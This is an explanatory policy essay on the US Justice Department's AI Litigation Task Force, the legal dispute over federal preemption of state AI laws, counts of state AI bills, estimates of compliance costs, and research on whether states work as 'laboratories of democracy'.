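# Federalism and "laboratories of democracy" in the debate over the DOJ AI Litigation Task Force

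## The Task Force and the dispute over state AI laws

The AI Litigation Task Force is a unit of the US Justice Department whose sole job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365, and Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on January 9, 2026. Trump and his allies argue that making the same companies follow different laws in different states burdens a national industry. Opponents in both parties say states should keep writing and testing rules while Congress has not enacted any. They often call the states laboratories of democracy, an idea that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis.

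The Constitution gives Congress certain powers, including power over commerce among the states, and leaves most others to the states. A state legislature can write rules on consumer protection or employment without federal permission, and a company that sells one product nationwide has to obey every state's rules.

Federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and Congress can choose how far it goes. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a national minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force. The federal minimum wage works like this, and many states set a higher one. A floor for AI would not end the patchwork of state laws, since each state could still exceed the minimum in its own way. Ceiling preemption also overrides the stronger state laws, so no state can require more of a company than federal law does. A moratorium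 bans state AI laws, or their enforcement, for a fixed number of years, whether or not Congress replaces them. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would bar state laws on AI development for three years.

A president cannot displace a state law just by signing an order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that point within days of Trump signing his order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is why the order created a team of litigators. If Congress will not preempt a state law, the administration has to persuade a judge to strike it down or persuade the state to drop it.

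### Why the president acted alone

Congress had twice declined in 2025 to block state AI laws itself. That spring the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them. Senate Republicans recast the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The moratorium came with no federal rules to replace the state ones, so the vote does not show how many senators would oppose a national standard that imposed real duties.

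In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard," as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. State officials had lobbied hard against preemption, and 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General in *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. On November 24, the law firm Faegre Drinker relayed reports that White House officials had put a draft executive order on hold, in *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025). Trump signed the order less than three weeks later.

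### What the order does

Trump opens the order (Federal Register, 2025) with three complaints about state laws. The first is that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second is that states increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. His example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," which he thinks may force models to produce false results. The third is that some state laws regulate beyond the state's borders.

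The administration's case against state AI laws has mixed two objections from the start, one to having fifty different regimes and the other to the content of particular laws such as Colorado's. Only the first is strictly about a patchwork. If every state copied Colorado's law word for word, the patchwork would be gone but Trump's objection to that law would remain, so evidence for one objection is not evidence for the other.

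The Task Force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy of maintaining American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. That standard gives the Attorney General wide discretion in choosing targets. The department may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful in some other way. In Colorado, the department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

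Other agencies got supporting jobs. The Secretary of Commerce had until March 11, 2026, to publish a review of state AI laws, identify the "onerous" ones, and refer some to the Task Force. Commerce also had to write new conditions for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a federal fund for extending internet service. States with laws on the onerous list would lose the program's "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks. Trump also told agencies to review their discretionary grants and consider withholding them unless a state either passed no conflicting AI law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce the one it had.

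The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when its statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs." The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but only after Commerce had published its list. Much of the order therefore depended on that list.

Trump also asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. He told them to leave some subjects to the states: child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. They could add other subjects. These exemptions apply only to the advisers' proposal, so the Task Force can still challenge a state child-safety law. The exemptions do not include safety rules for frontier developers,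 the companies that train the most capable general AI models.

The White House released the resulting four-page legislative framework on March 20, 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that are out of step with the administration's approach, and to pass laws protecting children, intellectual property and free speech, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Axios, in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), judged the framework more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and EPIC called it "light on protection." Congress had not enacted it by December 2026, and one sponsor of the leading House bill now wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, rather than limit how far states can go.

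### The record so far

Bondi's Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats the order's language but also specifies who serves on the Task Force. The Attorney General or her designee chairs it, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. Members come from the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, and from the Civil Division. Bondi did not name the Civil Rights Division, though she kept the power to add other members.

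Resistance in Congress began before the task force existed. Six days after Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to block federal spending to carry it out, Broadband Breakfast reported in *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. In late April, Axios found that the Commerce review, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were all more than a month overdue. The FTC released a proposed statement for comment on July 1. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal still used Colorado's law as an example of one that federal law would override, although Colorado had already repealed it.

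The Commerce Department seems never to have published its review. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, found no public list that spring. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override state laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not include a Commerce list. This evidence is weak, but a published list of condemned state laws would have been hard to miss.

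The department has acted in court against at least two state laws, both times in cases brought by companies. On April 24, 2026, it moved to join a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's discrimination law. Axios described this as the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*). It is unclear whether the Task Force was involved. The Justice Department's announcement (2026) quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and did not mention the Task Force. Axios asked whether the case was part of the work under Trump's order and got no immediate answer. Jenner & Block thought the intervention could well be a product of the order, but noted that the department's complaint does not mention effects outside Colorado.

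In the first federal case against a state AI law, the government objected to what Colorado's law required and did not base the case on the burden of fifty different state regimes. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, so no court ruled on the case.

The second case concerns AI "nudification," which turns ordinary pictures of people into nude or sexual ones. Minnesota banned it in May 2026 by a combined legislative vote of 197 to 1. Owners of websites and apps face penalties of up to $500,000 if they let users make such images. xAI sued on July 27, days before the law took effect. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a document that lets the government give a court its views without joining the case.

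*The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (The Next Web) reports that the department took no side on whether the judge should temporarily block the law. The department said it shared Minnesota's aim but objected that the state had gone further than Congress did in its statutes on sexual imagery. Federal law requires that a person act knowingly, and it applies to images of adults only when they have not consented. The department gave the example of an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law might cover but federal law would not. *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that the department also cited Trump's December order.

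This filing is more closely linked to the Task Force because Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed it, and whoever holds that office is the Task Force's vice chair. But the Associate Attorney General also oversees much of the department's ordinary civil litigation, and both news accounts attribute the filing to the department without mentioning the Task Force.

The choice of target is odd because the White House had said it would not go after state laws that protect children and consumers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, had estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 depicting children. The department's objection also shows why it matters whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. Under a federal floor, states may pass stricter laws. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's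 law, citing the undisputed harm from such tools and xAI's delay in suing, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The Associated Press wrote in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law. That seems inconsistent with the Colorado intervention, unless one counts only suits that the government starts itself. No such suit appears in the press accounts of 2026.

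The order did not stop state legislators either. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. But some of the administration's influence may not appear in court records. Axios reported that White House officials were calling legislators in Republican states to get bills changed.

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the AI Litigation Task Force despite the similar name. Its announced job is to police the misuse of AI, whereas the AI Litigation Task Force exists to challenge state laws. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the new group is meant to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026). It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement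 involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The two arguments

The patchwork argument is stronger for AI models than for the example Trump gave when he signed the order. He said that if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states, "you could forget it," but he was talking about data centers and their power supplies, which the order largely leaves to the states. An AI model is much the same in Ohio as in Oregon, and its developer cannot easily make a separate one for each state. The developer has to satisfy every state's law at once, which often means following the strictest. The work of tracking and meeting many different duties is not much smaller for a small company, so it falls hardest on start-ups. State laws can also spill over, because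 a single legislature can shape a product for users in 49 other states who never voted for its members.

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws impose costs that a single national rule would not, and that these costs are large enough to slow AI companies down, especially small ones. Evidence for this would include conflicting laws already in force, compliance costs that rise with the number of states, or start-ups that avoid certain markets. Supporters more often cite a count of over 1,000 state AI bills, which does not measure any of these.

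The laboratories argument starts from the fact that there is no general federal AI law. If a court or Congress removes a state's rule today, nothing replaces it for many harms. Nobody knows yet which AI rules work. A state that tries a rule bears most of the risk of getting it wrong, while other states and Congress can copy, fix or avoid the rule. People can hold this view without wanting fifty separate regimes permanently. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

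This argument also depends on facts. State laws must protect people in ways that existing federal law does not, and legislators must learn from one another's results. If they do learn, later laws should differ from earlier ones in ways that reflect those results. The argument would be weaker if states copied each other's bills before seeing any results, or if the harm from one state's lax rules fell mostly on people in other states.

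## Counts of state AI bills and the cost of complying with them

Supporters of preemption usually begin by citing the number of state AI bills. The White House fact sheet on Trump's order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that states had introduced "over 1,000 different AI bills" and so created a patchwork of rules. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeated the number at the signing ceremony. He said that over 100 of the bills had passed and that a quarter of them came from California, New York and Illinois, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). A draft of the order also included the 1,000 figure, but the signed version did not. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank,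 notes that Sacks was citing 1,200 bills in 2026.

A bill imposes no obligations until it passes, so these counts measure legislators' interest in AI. Estimating how much law companies face requires knowing what the counts include and how many of the bills pass.

### From 1,136 bills to 26 laws

The best-documented count comes from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for paying clients. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, including bills that set up study committees, fund AI education, protect a "right to compute," or deal with self-driving cars or facial recognition. It also counts New York's companion bills separately, so one proposal there can appear twice among the bills introduced. Other totals include some federal bills. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*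 that the thousand-odd bills of early 2025 were mostly, but not all, state bills.

By November 21, 2025, MultiState had counted 1,136 state AI bills for the year, of which states had enacted 136, or 12 percent. That rate is ordinary, since fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law. MultiState found in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) that 110 of the 136 laws place no mandate on private developers, which build AI systems, or private deployers, which use them in their business. The most common subject was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, and most of those laws penalize whoever makes or spreads the fake. Another 19 laws cover only government's own use of AI.

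That leaves 26 laws with duties for private companies, about 2.3 percent of the bills introduced. Hayden describes them as laws that directly regulate AI companies, but this overstates the evidence for the patchwork argument, since MultiState lists only ten of them as mandates on developers. The other 16 bind deployers, including health insurers, food delivery platforms and electric utilities. Some of the ten are also very narrow, such as an Oregon law that stops anything that is not human from using the title of nurse.

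MultiState's final figures for 2025, in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, are slightly higher, at 1,208 bills and 144 laws, 28 of them with private mandates. The share of bills that became laws with private mandates is still 2.3 percent. MultiState's tracker now shows 145 laws.

Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). In *The State of State AI*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counted 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI.

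| Who counted | What they counted in 2025 | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, including budgets and study committees | 1,208 | 144 |
| NCSL, in IAPP | Private-sector AI bills | 589 | not given |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development or use | 210 | 20 |

Much of the remainder concerns government. Students at the University of Florida sorted NCSL's bills by theme for *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026). The largest group by far, with 223 bills, dealt with how public bodies buy, use and oversee AI. States that introduce many bills don't always pass many. Across the five most common topics, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them, according to AEI's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*.

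Hayden reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, contain rules specifically for developers or deployers. He must have used a narrower test than MultiState, whose 26 laws from 2025 alone come from 13 states. He may have left out some laws aimed at a single profession. Because the tests differ, subtracting MultiState's 26 laws from his 33 does not show how many such laws states passed in 2023 and 2024. His memo does not list the 33 laws, so readers cannot reconcile the two counts law by law. The proportions are roughly similar, at 12 percent of enacted laws in Hayden's count and 19 percent in MultiState's.

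Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made a third estimate in 2025, during the fight over the ten-year moratorium. For *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* (2025), he looked through the bills and reviewed other people's analyses. Roughly 40 percent of the bills did not seem to be about AI at all, and roughly 90 percent of the rest did not seem to impose specific requirements on AI developers. That would leave about 60 of 1,000 bills. Adler also estimated that four in five state bills fail, which would turn 60 bills into about 12 laws, close to the ten that MultiState lists for developers. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so of the bills proposed in a given year mattered for frontier AI development. These are one critic's rounded judgments, but Dean Ball, a former official in Trump's White House science office, reached a similar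 view. He said that only a few dozen of the 1,000-plus bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives MultiState's count as 1,561 by March. Halfway through the year, 29 states had enacted AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Part of the gap is due to Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota holding regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure may also have held some states back, though the number of laws had not fallen dramatically. A final count of 2026 laws will probably come after the year ends, as MultiState's did for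 2025.

### Why a few laws can still be a burden

Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that what a company has to do depends on what the laws say and whom they cover, and that one law in a large state can matter more than a hundred elsewhere. The White House made this point in its fact sheet when it objected to letting the most restrictive states "dictate national AI policy." MultiState's list supports it. California, New York and Illinois passed 11 of the 26 laws with private mandates, or 42 percent, well above the quarter that Sacks mentioned. California alone passed eight, including SB 53, its safety law for frontier developers, which in practice reaches models sold nationwide. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI start-ups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that such laws also impose costs on small developers with no ties to the state.

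Those objections are about how strict the laws are, but state laws also differ in their definitions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December 1, 2026 panel in Washington where Matt Schruers spoke. Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies, worried that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which laws cover them. A company then has to pay a lawyer to check each definition, even if it turns out to owe the same duties everywhere. Hayden rejects the patchwork label because states "share very similar concerns," but he concedes that their laws do not all use the same definitions. His argument does not help a company much, since it has to comply with the wording of each statute.

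Schruers also described conflicting duties. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information they could use to do so. A company can comply with a limit on retention by checking a user's age and then deleting the data, but a ban on collecting the data could make the check impossible. If both duties are in one state's law, the problem is bad drafting, and Congress could make the same mistake. If they are in different states' laws, the company can usually treat users in each state differently, although doing so costs money.

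Age-verification rules belong to online safety law in general, but some apply to AI. A 2025 Texas law requires age checks on websites that offer the public tools for making sexual material harmful to minors. According to Hayden, the chatbot laws that California and New Hampshire passed to protect minors do not require companies to verify ages.

Duties on hiring software can add up without contradicting one another. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a Fortune opinion piece by James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, describes a hiring tool that must meet California's record-keeping and bias-testing rules, Colorado's impact assessments and New York City's independent audits. A company can do all of these things, but it has to pay for each. The example is now out of date because Colorado has since replaced its law. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers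 Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes the new law as built around transparency and consumer rights, with a liability regime that still encourages companies to adopt internal safeguards like those in the original. New York City's rule is local, so a count of state laws doesn't include it.

Adler asked critics to point out contradictions directly instead of implying them with a bill count. The age-check example is a start, but neither it nor the hiring tool example shows two state AI laws that a company cannot obey at once. Frontier AI bills have tended to converge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies four measures that recur in state and international legislation. The complaint about repetition is better supported. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, says the central problem is the lack of consistency and that a company with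 users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. How serious this problem is depends on the cost of compliance.

### What the cost figures measure

The largest figure in circulation comes from CCIA, whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Over nine-tenths of the figure is therefore a forecast about economic growth, and it is almost no help in estimating what companies spend on compliance.

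Richardson and Tanenblatt, who work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, write that the self-driving vehicle start-up PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 to deal with American AI regulation and ended up paying over $344,000 per deployment. They add that the company went out of business in late 2025 but give no evidence that compliance costs were the reason.

The number comes from Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*. Weiyue Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Shaoshan Liu its chief executive, so this is a company's account of its own costs. They give $344,000 as the average compliance cost of a deployment project, against about $150,000 for research and development. PerceptIn operated in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, and the three cases for which they give costs are all foreign:

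- In China, there were no rules for testing the vehicles. The company spent $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, on a test site where it could gather results and persuade officials that its service was safe.
- In a European city, officials wanted a plan for handling risks in 40 scenarios. PerceptIn had set aside 20 days of staff time and $10,000, but the work took 400 days and cost $200,000.
- In Japan, the company spent $500,000 over two years on promotion and preparation to win the government's confidence.

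Richardson and Tanenblatt therefore compared the budget for one European city with a worldwide average and blamed American regulation for the difference. Wu and Liu name no US state AI laws, and their paper dates from January 2023, before states had enacted any of the laws in Hayden's and MultiState's counts, except perhaps a few passed that month. In China, the cost arose because there were no rules.

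PerceptIn's American experience lends the patchwork argument some support. Wu and Liu (2021) explain in an earlier paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape*, that the company had to seek permission city by city in the United States. Its test data and safety plans from California gave it no advantage when it applied in Indiana. In Japan, by contrast, the national ministry's endorsement meant that it did not have to repeat the initial certification at a second site. Across all its markets, the company spent 42 percent of its annual budget on regulatory issues. This is good evidence that repeated approvals are expensive for a small company. But the approvals were for vehicles on public streets, where local conditions matter, and Wu and Liu accept that separate permits may make sense in states with different traffic. Few of the state AI laws in MultiState's list require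 a company to get permission before it launches a product.

Richardson and Tanenblatt also credit "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" with finding that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs takes a start-up's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. The source is again PerceptIn. The Kennedy School's student journal published a version of the company's account, *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. The margins come from Wu and Liu's made-up example of a start-up with $2 million in revenue whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. The same increase takes a "tech giant," to which they give only $20 million in revenue, from 22 percent to 20 percent. The arithmetic is correct and shows why fixed costs hurt small firms more, but it cannot show how much any state law adds to those costs. Wu and Liu propose a global standard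 and a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, far more than the minimal regulation the White House wants.

The other widely used estimate concerns privacy. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, calculated that 50 state privacy laws would cost businesses outside each state $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, published the study. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited it in a statement on privacy and AI.

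Castro and colleagues did not add up what companies had spent. They built the estimate in steps:

1. They scored each state by the number of privacy restrictions it had passed since 2003. They then added a fraction of every other state's restrictions, with more weight for states that have large consumer and advertising industries.
2. They multiplied each state's score by a measure of how heavily each industry relies on data, which they based on software spending per worker.
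3. They compared the result with industry profits, and found that one more point on this index went with profits 0.39 percent lower.
4. They imagined all 50 states passing privacy laws over 15 years and assigned each state a strictness score of ten, four or two.

For California's 2018 privacy law, counted as ten restrictions, the method gives a loss of 3.9 percent of the state's $1.19 trillion in yearly profits, or $46 billion.

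The patchwork argument concerns differences among state laws, but the score counts restrictions without measuring whether they differ from state to state. The model therefore assigns the same cost to 50 identical laws as to 50 conflicting ones with the same number of restrictions. A strict federal law would cost companies money too, so the $1 trillion figure does not measure the savings from replacing state laws with a single federal one. The score's link to profits is also uncertain, because the model accounts for the size of each state's economy but not for other lasting differences between states such as California and Texas.

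The forecast has been wrong in both directions. Castro and colleagues assumed that 32 states would have privacy laws within five years. Four years later there were 20, according to Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce. But Castro and colleagues had expected most states other than Virginia to pass lenient laws, and most of the 20 followed Virginia's approach, which they had rated as strict. When states copy one another, companies also have fewer differences to manage, which the model cannot account for.

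### Whether small firms are exempt

Castro and colleagues estimate that small businesses, defined as those with fewer than 50 workers, would pay $20 billion to $23 billion of the yearly out-of-state cost. They allocate the cost by payroll, but many firms of that size do not have to follow the laws. They note that California's law covered a business only if it had over $25 million in revenue, bought or sold the personal information of more than 50,000 residents, or made most of its money from selling such information. Virginia and Colorado generally exempted companies with data on fewer than 100,000 consumers in the state. Because the payroll method does not account for these thresholds, it probably overstates what small firms would pay.

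Thresholds of this kind help an AI start-up less, because five people can run an app with 100,000 users. Among the state AI laws, SB 53 reserves its main duties for large frontier developers. MultiState's summaries of the other 25 laws mention no size limit, though they are short and could leave one out. Many of these laws require little. In Maine, a small shop whose chatbot could be mistaken for a person must tell customers that the chatbot is a machine, which should cost almost nothing.

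Companies that sell hiring software have more reason to worry. Richardson and Tanenblatt say that in many places a three-person team building such a tool has the same basic obligations as a company with a thousand employees. An independent audit may cost the small team nearly as much as it costs the large company. Neither PerceptIn's accounts nor ITIF's model includes the price of an audit.

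## States as places to test AI laws

Even high compliance costs might be justified if state laws showed which AI rules work. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, defended state AI laws at the Washington panel where Schruers complained of conflicting duties. "These are laboratories of democracy," he said, as Keith reported. Fiefia said states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

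### Brandeis and the ice license

The idea comes from a lawsuit over a 1925 Oklahoma law that declared ice-making a public business and required a license for it. Applicants had to prove that their community needed more ice, and a state commission could reject them if the existing plants were sufficient. The New State Ice Company, which had a license and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued Liebmann, who had started building a rival plant without a license.

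Six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the requirement in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Justice George Sutherland wrote for them that it shut out competitors instead of protecting customers, and so violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. He added that people could now make their own ice with a kitchen appliance. He said states may experiment, but may not override constitutional liberties in doing so.

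Brandeis dissented, joined by one colleague. He wrote during the Depression, when many people blamed unbridled competition for the slump and wanted government to limit entry into crowded industries. Brandeis called the objections to this idea "obvious and grave" and did not claim that it would work, but he thought judges should let a state find out. He wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country."

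Brandeis wanted both the states and the nation to have the power to experiment, so his dissent gives Congress no reason to stay out of AI regulation. It is a stronger objection to the Task Force, which asks judges to strike down state laws. But the Task Force could argue that a state law regulates commerce in other states, which would mean the experiment is not confined to the state that chose it.

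Ice was a good subject for a contained experiment because an ice plant mostly serves customers nearby. The effects of Oklahoma's law were harder to judge. The company's lawyers told the court that the industry had noticeably improved since 1925, and the secretary of the ice makers' association testified that its members now had better machinery and gave better service. Liebmann's lawyers replied that the members could have made these improvements without the law. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, and legislators in five other states introduced bills. Brandeis listed these in a footnote without discussing whether Oklahoma's results had persuaded the legislators in those states.

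A state law works as an experiment only if most of its effects stay inside the state, somebody measures them, and other states wait for the results before copying the law.

### Whether states will take the risk

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, asked whether federalism promotes innovation at all. The problem is that a state bears the losses from its own failures, while every other state can copy its successes without sharing those losses. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, credit her with showing that uncoordinated local governments free-ride on one another and waste effort on duplicate trials. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, instead describes her model as one in which politicians gain by outperforming their neighbors but do not adjust their choices to what those neighbors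 do. The free-rider argument is easiest to follow in the later models.

Cai and Treisman imagine three districts that choose, in each of two periods, between a familiar policy and a risky one. To use invented numbers, suppose the risky policy works half the time, and that a district gains 10 per period if it succeeds and loses 18 if it fails. Trying the policy for one period then loses 4 on average. But a district can repeat a success in the second period, which adds 5 on average, so a district acting alone gains an average of 1 over the two periods.

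Now suppose one state is already running a trial. If a second state tries a different policy with the same odds, the chance that at least one of them works rises from 50 to 75 percent. That increase is worth 2.5 to the second state, less than the 4 it would lose by running the trial, so it waits. But all three states can copy a success, so the second trial would be worth 7.5 to them together. That is more than the 4 lost, so the states as a group would be better off if the second trial ran.

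A national government can try different policies in different places. Cai and Treisman find that it usually runs at least as many local experiments as independent local governments would, and often more. They cite a survey that counted well over 100 British pilot schemes in about five years, including payments to keep teenagers in school in 15 areas. Wiseman and Owen, two legal scholars who studied farming, natural resources, education and welfare, also point to rigorous experiments that federal agencies designed and largely ran.

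Cai and Treisman also find that national politicians can experiment too much, because they can put risky trials in districts whose votes they do not need. Cai and Treisman assume that national institutions work as well as local ones, which is a large assumption to make about Congress and AI. If Congress passes nothing, there would be no legislative experiments without the states.

Strumpf's results are more favorable to states. He assumes that a national government must use the same policy everywhere, and finds that it still experiments more than states would if the states are numerous or similar. But when there are several untested policies, states may experiment more, since each learns more by trying something its neighbor has not. AI regulation seems to fit this case, because legislators can choose among audits, disclosure rules, liability and bans.

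But a state has no reason to make its experiment useful to others, as the economist Steven Callander explained to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), so it picks the policy that suits it best even if its neighbors would learn more from a slightly different one.

The free-rider theory predicts too little state experimentation, while supporters of preemption complain of too much. The large number of AI bills seems to support the complaint, although few of them became laws that bind private companies. Both problems can exist at once, because states try too little when they bear the cost of an experiment and others share the benefit, and too much when they get the benefit and others bear the cost. Cai and Treisman conclude that preventing experiments of the second kind should make people better off. Whether states experiment too much with AI laws therefore depends largely on how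 much of each law's cost falls outside the state that passed it.

### Whether states wait for results

States sometimes copy each other's laws without reading them closely. Strumpf retells the story of California's Fair Trade Law of 1931, which ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

The best evidence that states can do better comes from health insurance. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied changes that states made to the Children's Health Insurance Program from 1998 to 2001. He compared each state with every other state each year to see which ones its program came to resemble. States were more likely to imitate states with successful policies than states with failing ones. Evidence of success had more influence when a change lowered costs than when it raised them, and more influence on legislatures than on administrative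 agencies.

This is real learning, but it was easier because every state was running a version of the same program, so officials could compare results directly. State AI laws have different aims, from reducing deepfakes to making hiring fairer, and no shared measure of success. The extra interest in cheap policies also suggests that legislators choose which results to notice. *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017) warns that in an imperfect democracy, the lessons politicians learn from experiments can fail to benefit the public.

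DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, looked at a much wider range of laws. They collected 602 state policies from the 1950s through the 2010s, on subjects such as education, guns and taxes. For each year, they estimated the chance that a state without a policy would adopt it, and checked whether earlier adoption by nearby, demographically similar or politically similar states predicted the next adoption.

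Until about 2000, the best predictor of a state adopting a policy was adoption by nearby states. Since then, it has been adoption by states under the same party's control. Estimates for the 2010s imply that if a policy was unusually common among governments run by the same party, a one-party state's odds of adopting it in a given year were about 1.9 times what they would have been without that pattern. For a policy unusually common among nearby states, the figure was about 1.5.

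Party control might only reflect what voters want, so DellaVigna and Kim added survey data on voters' policy views and data on migration between states. The effect of party control hardly changed. Among policies that economists had already evaluated, they found that party now plays a significant role in the spread of both effective and ineffective ones.

That is discouraging for the laboratories argument, but it does not show that results never matter. DellaVigna and Kim did not know how well most of the 602 policies worked, and their data stop around 2020, before the current wave of AI laws. They also warn that most of their findings describe patterns without proving causes. Still, anyone who expects the best AI law to spread on its merits needs a reason to think AI will be different.

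They simulated which states would follow if California introduced a policy in 2000. Under the adoption patterns of the 1990s, the policy spread mostly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it.

### Rules that cross state lines

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, argue that state AI rules affect people in other states and spread before anyone has tested them. If they are right, the rules don't meet Brandeis's condition, because people elsewhere bear some of the risk.

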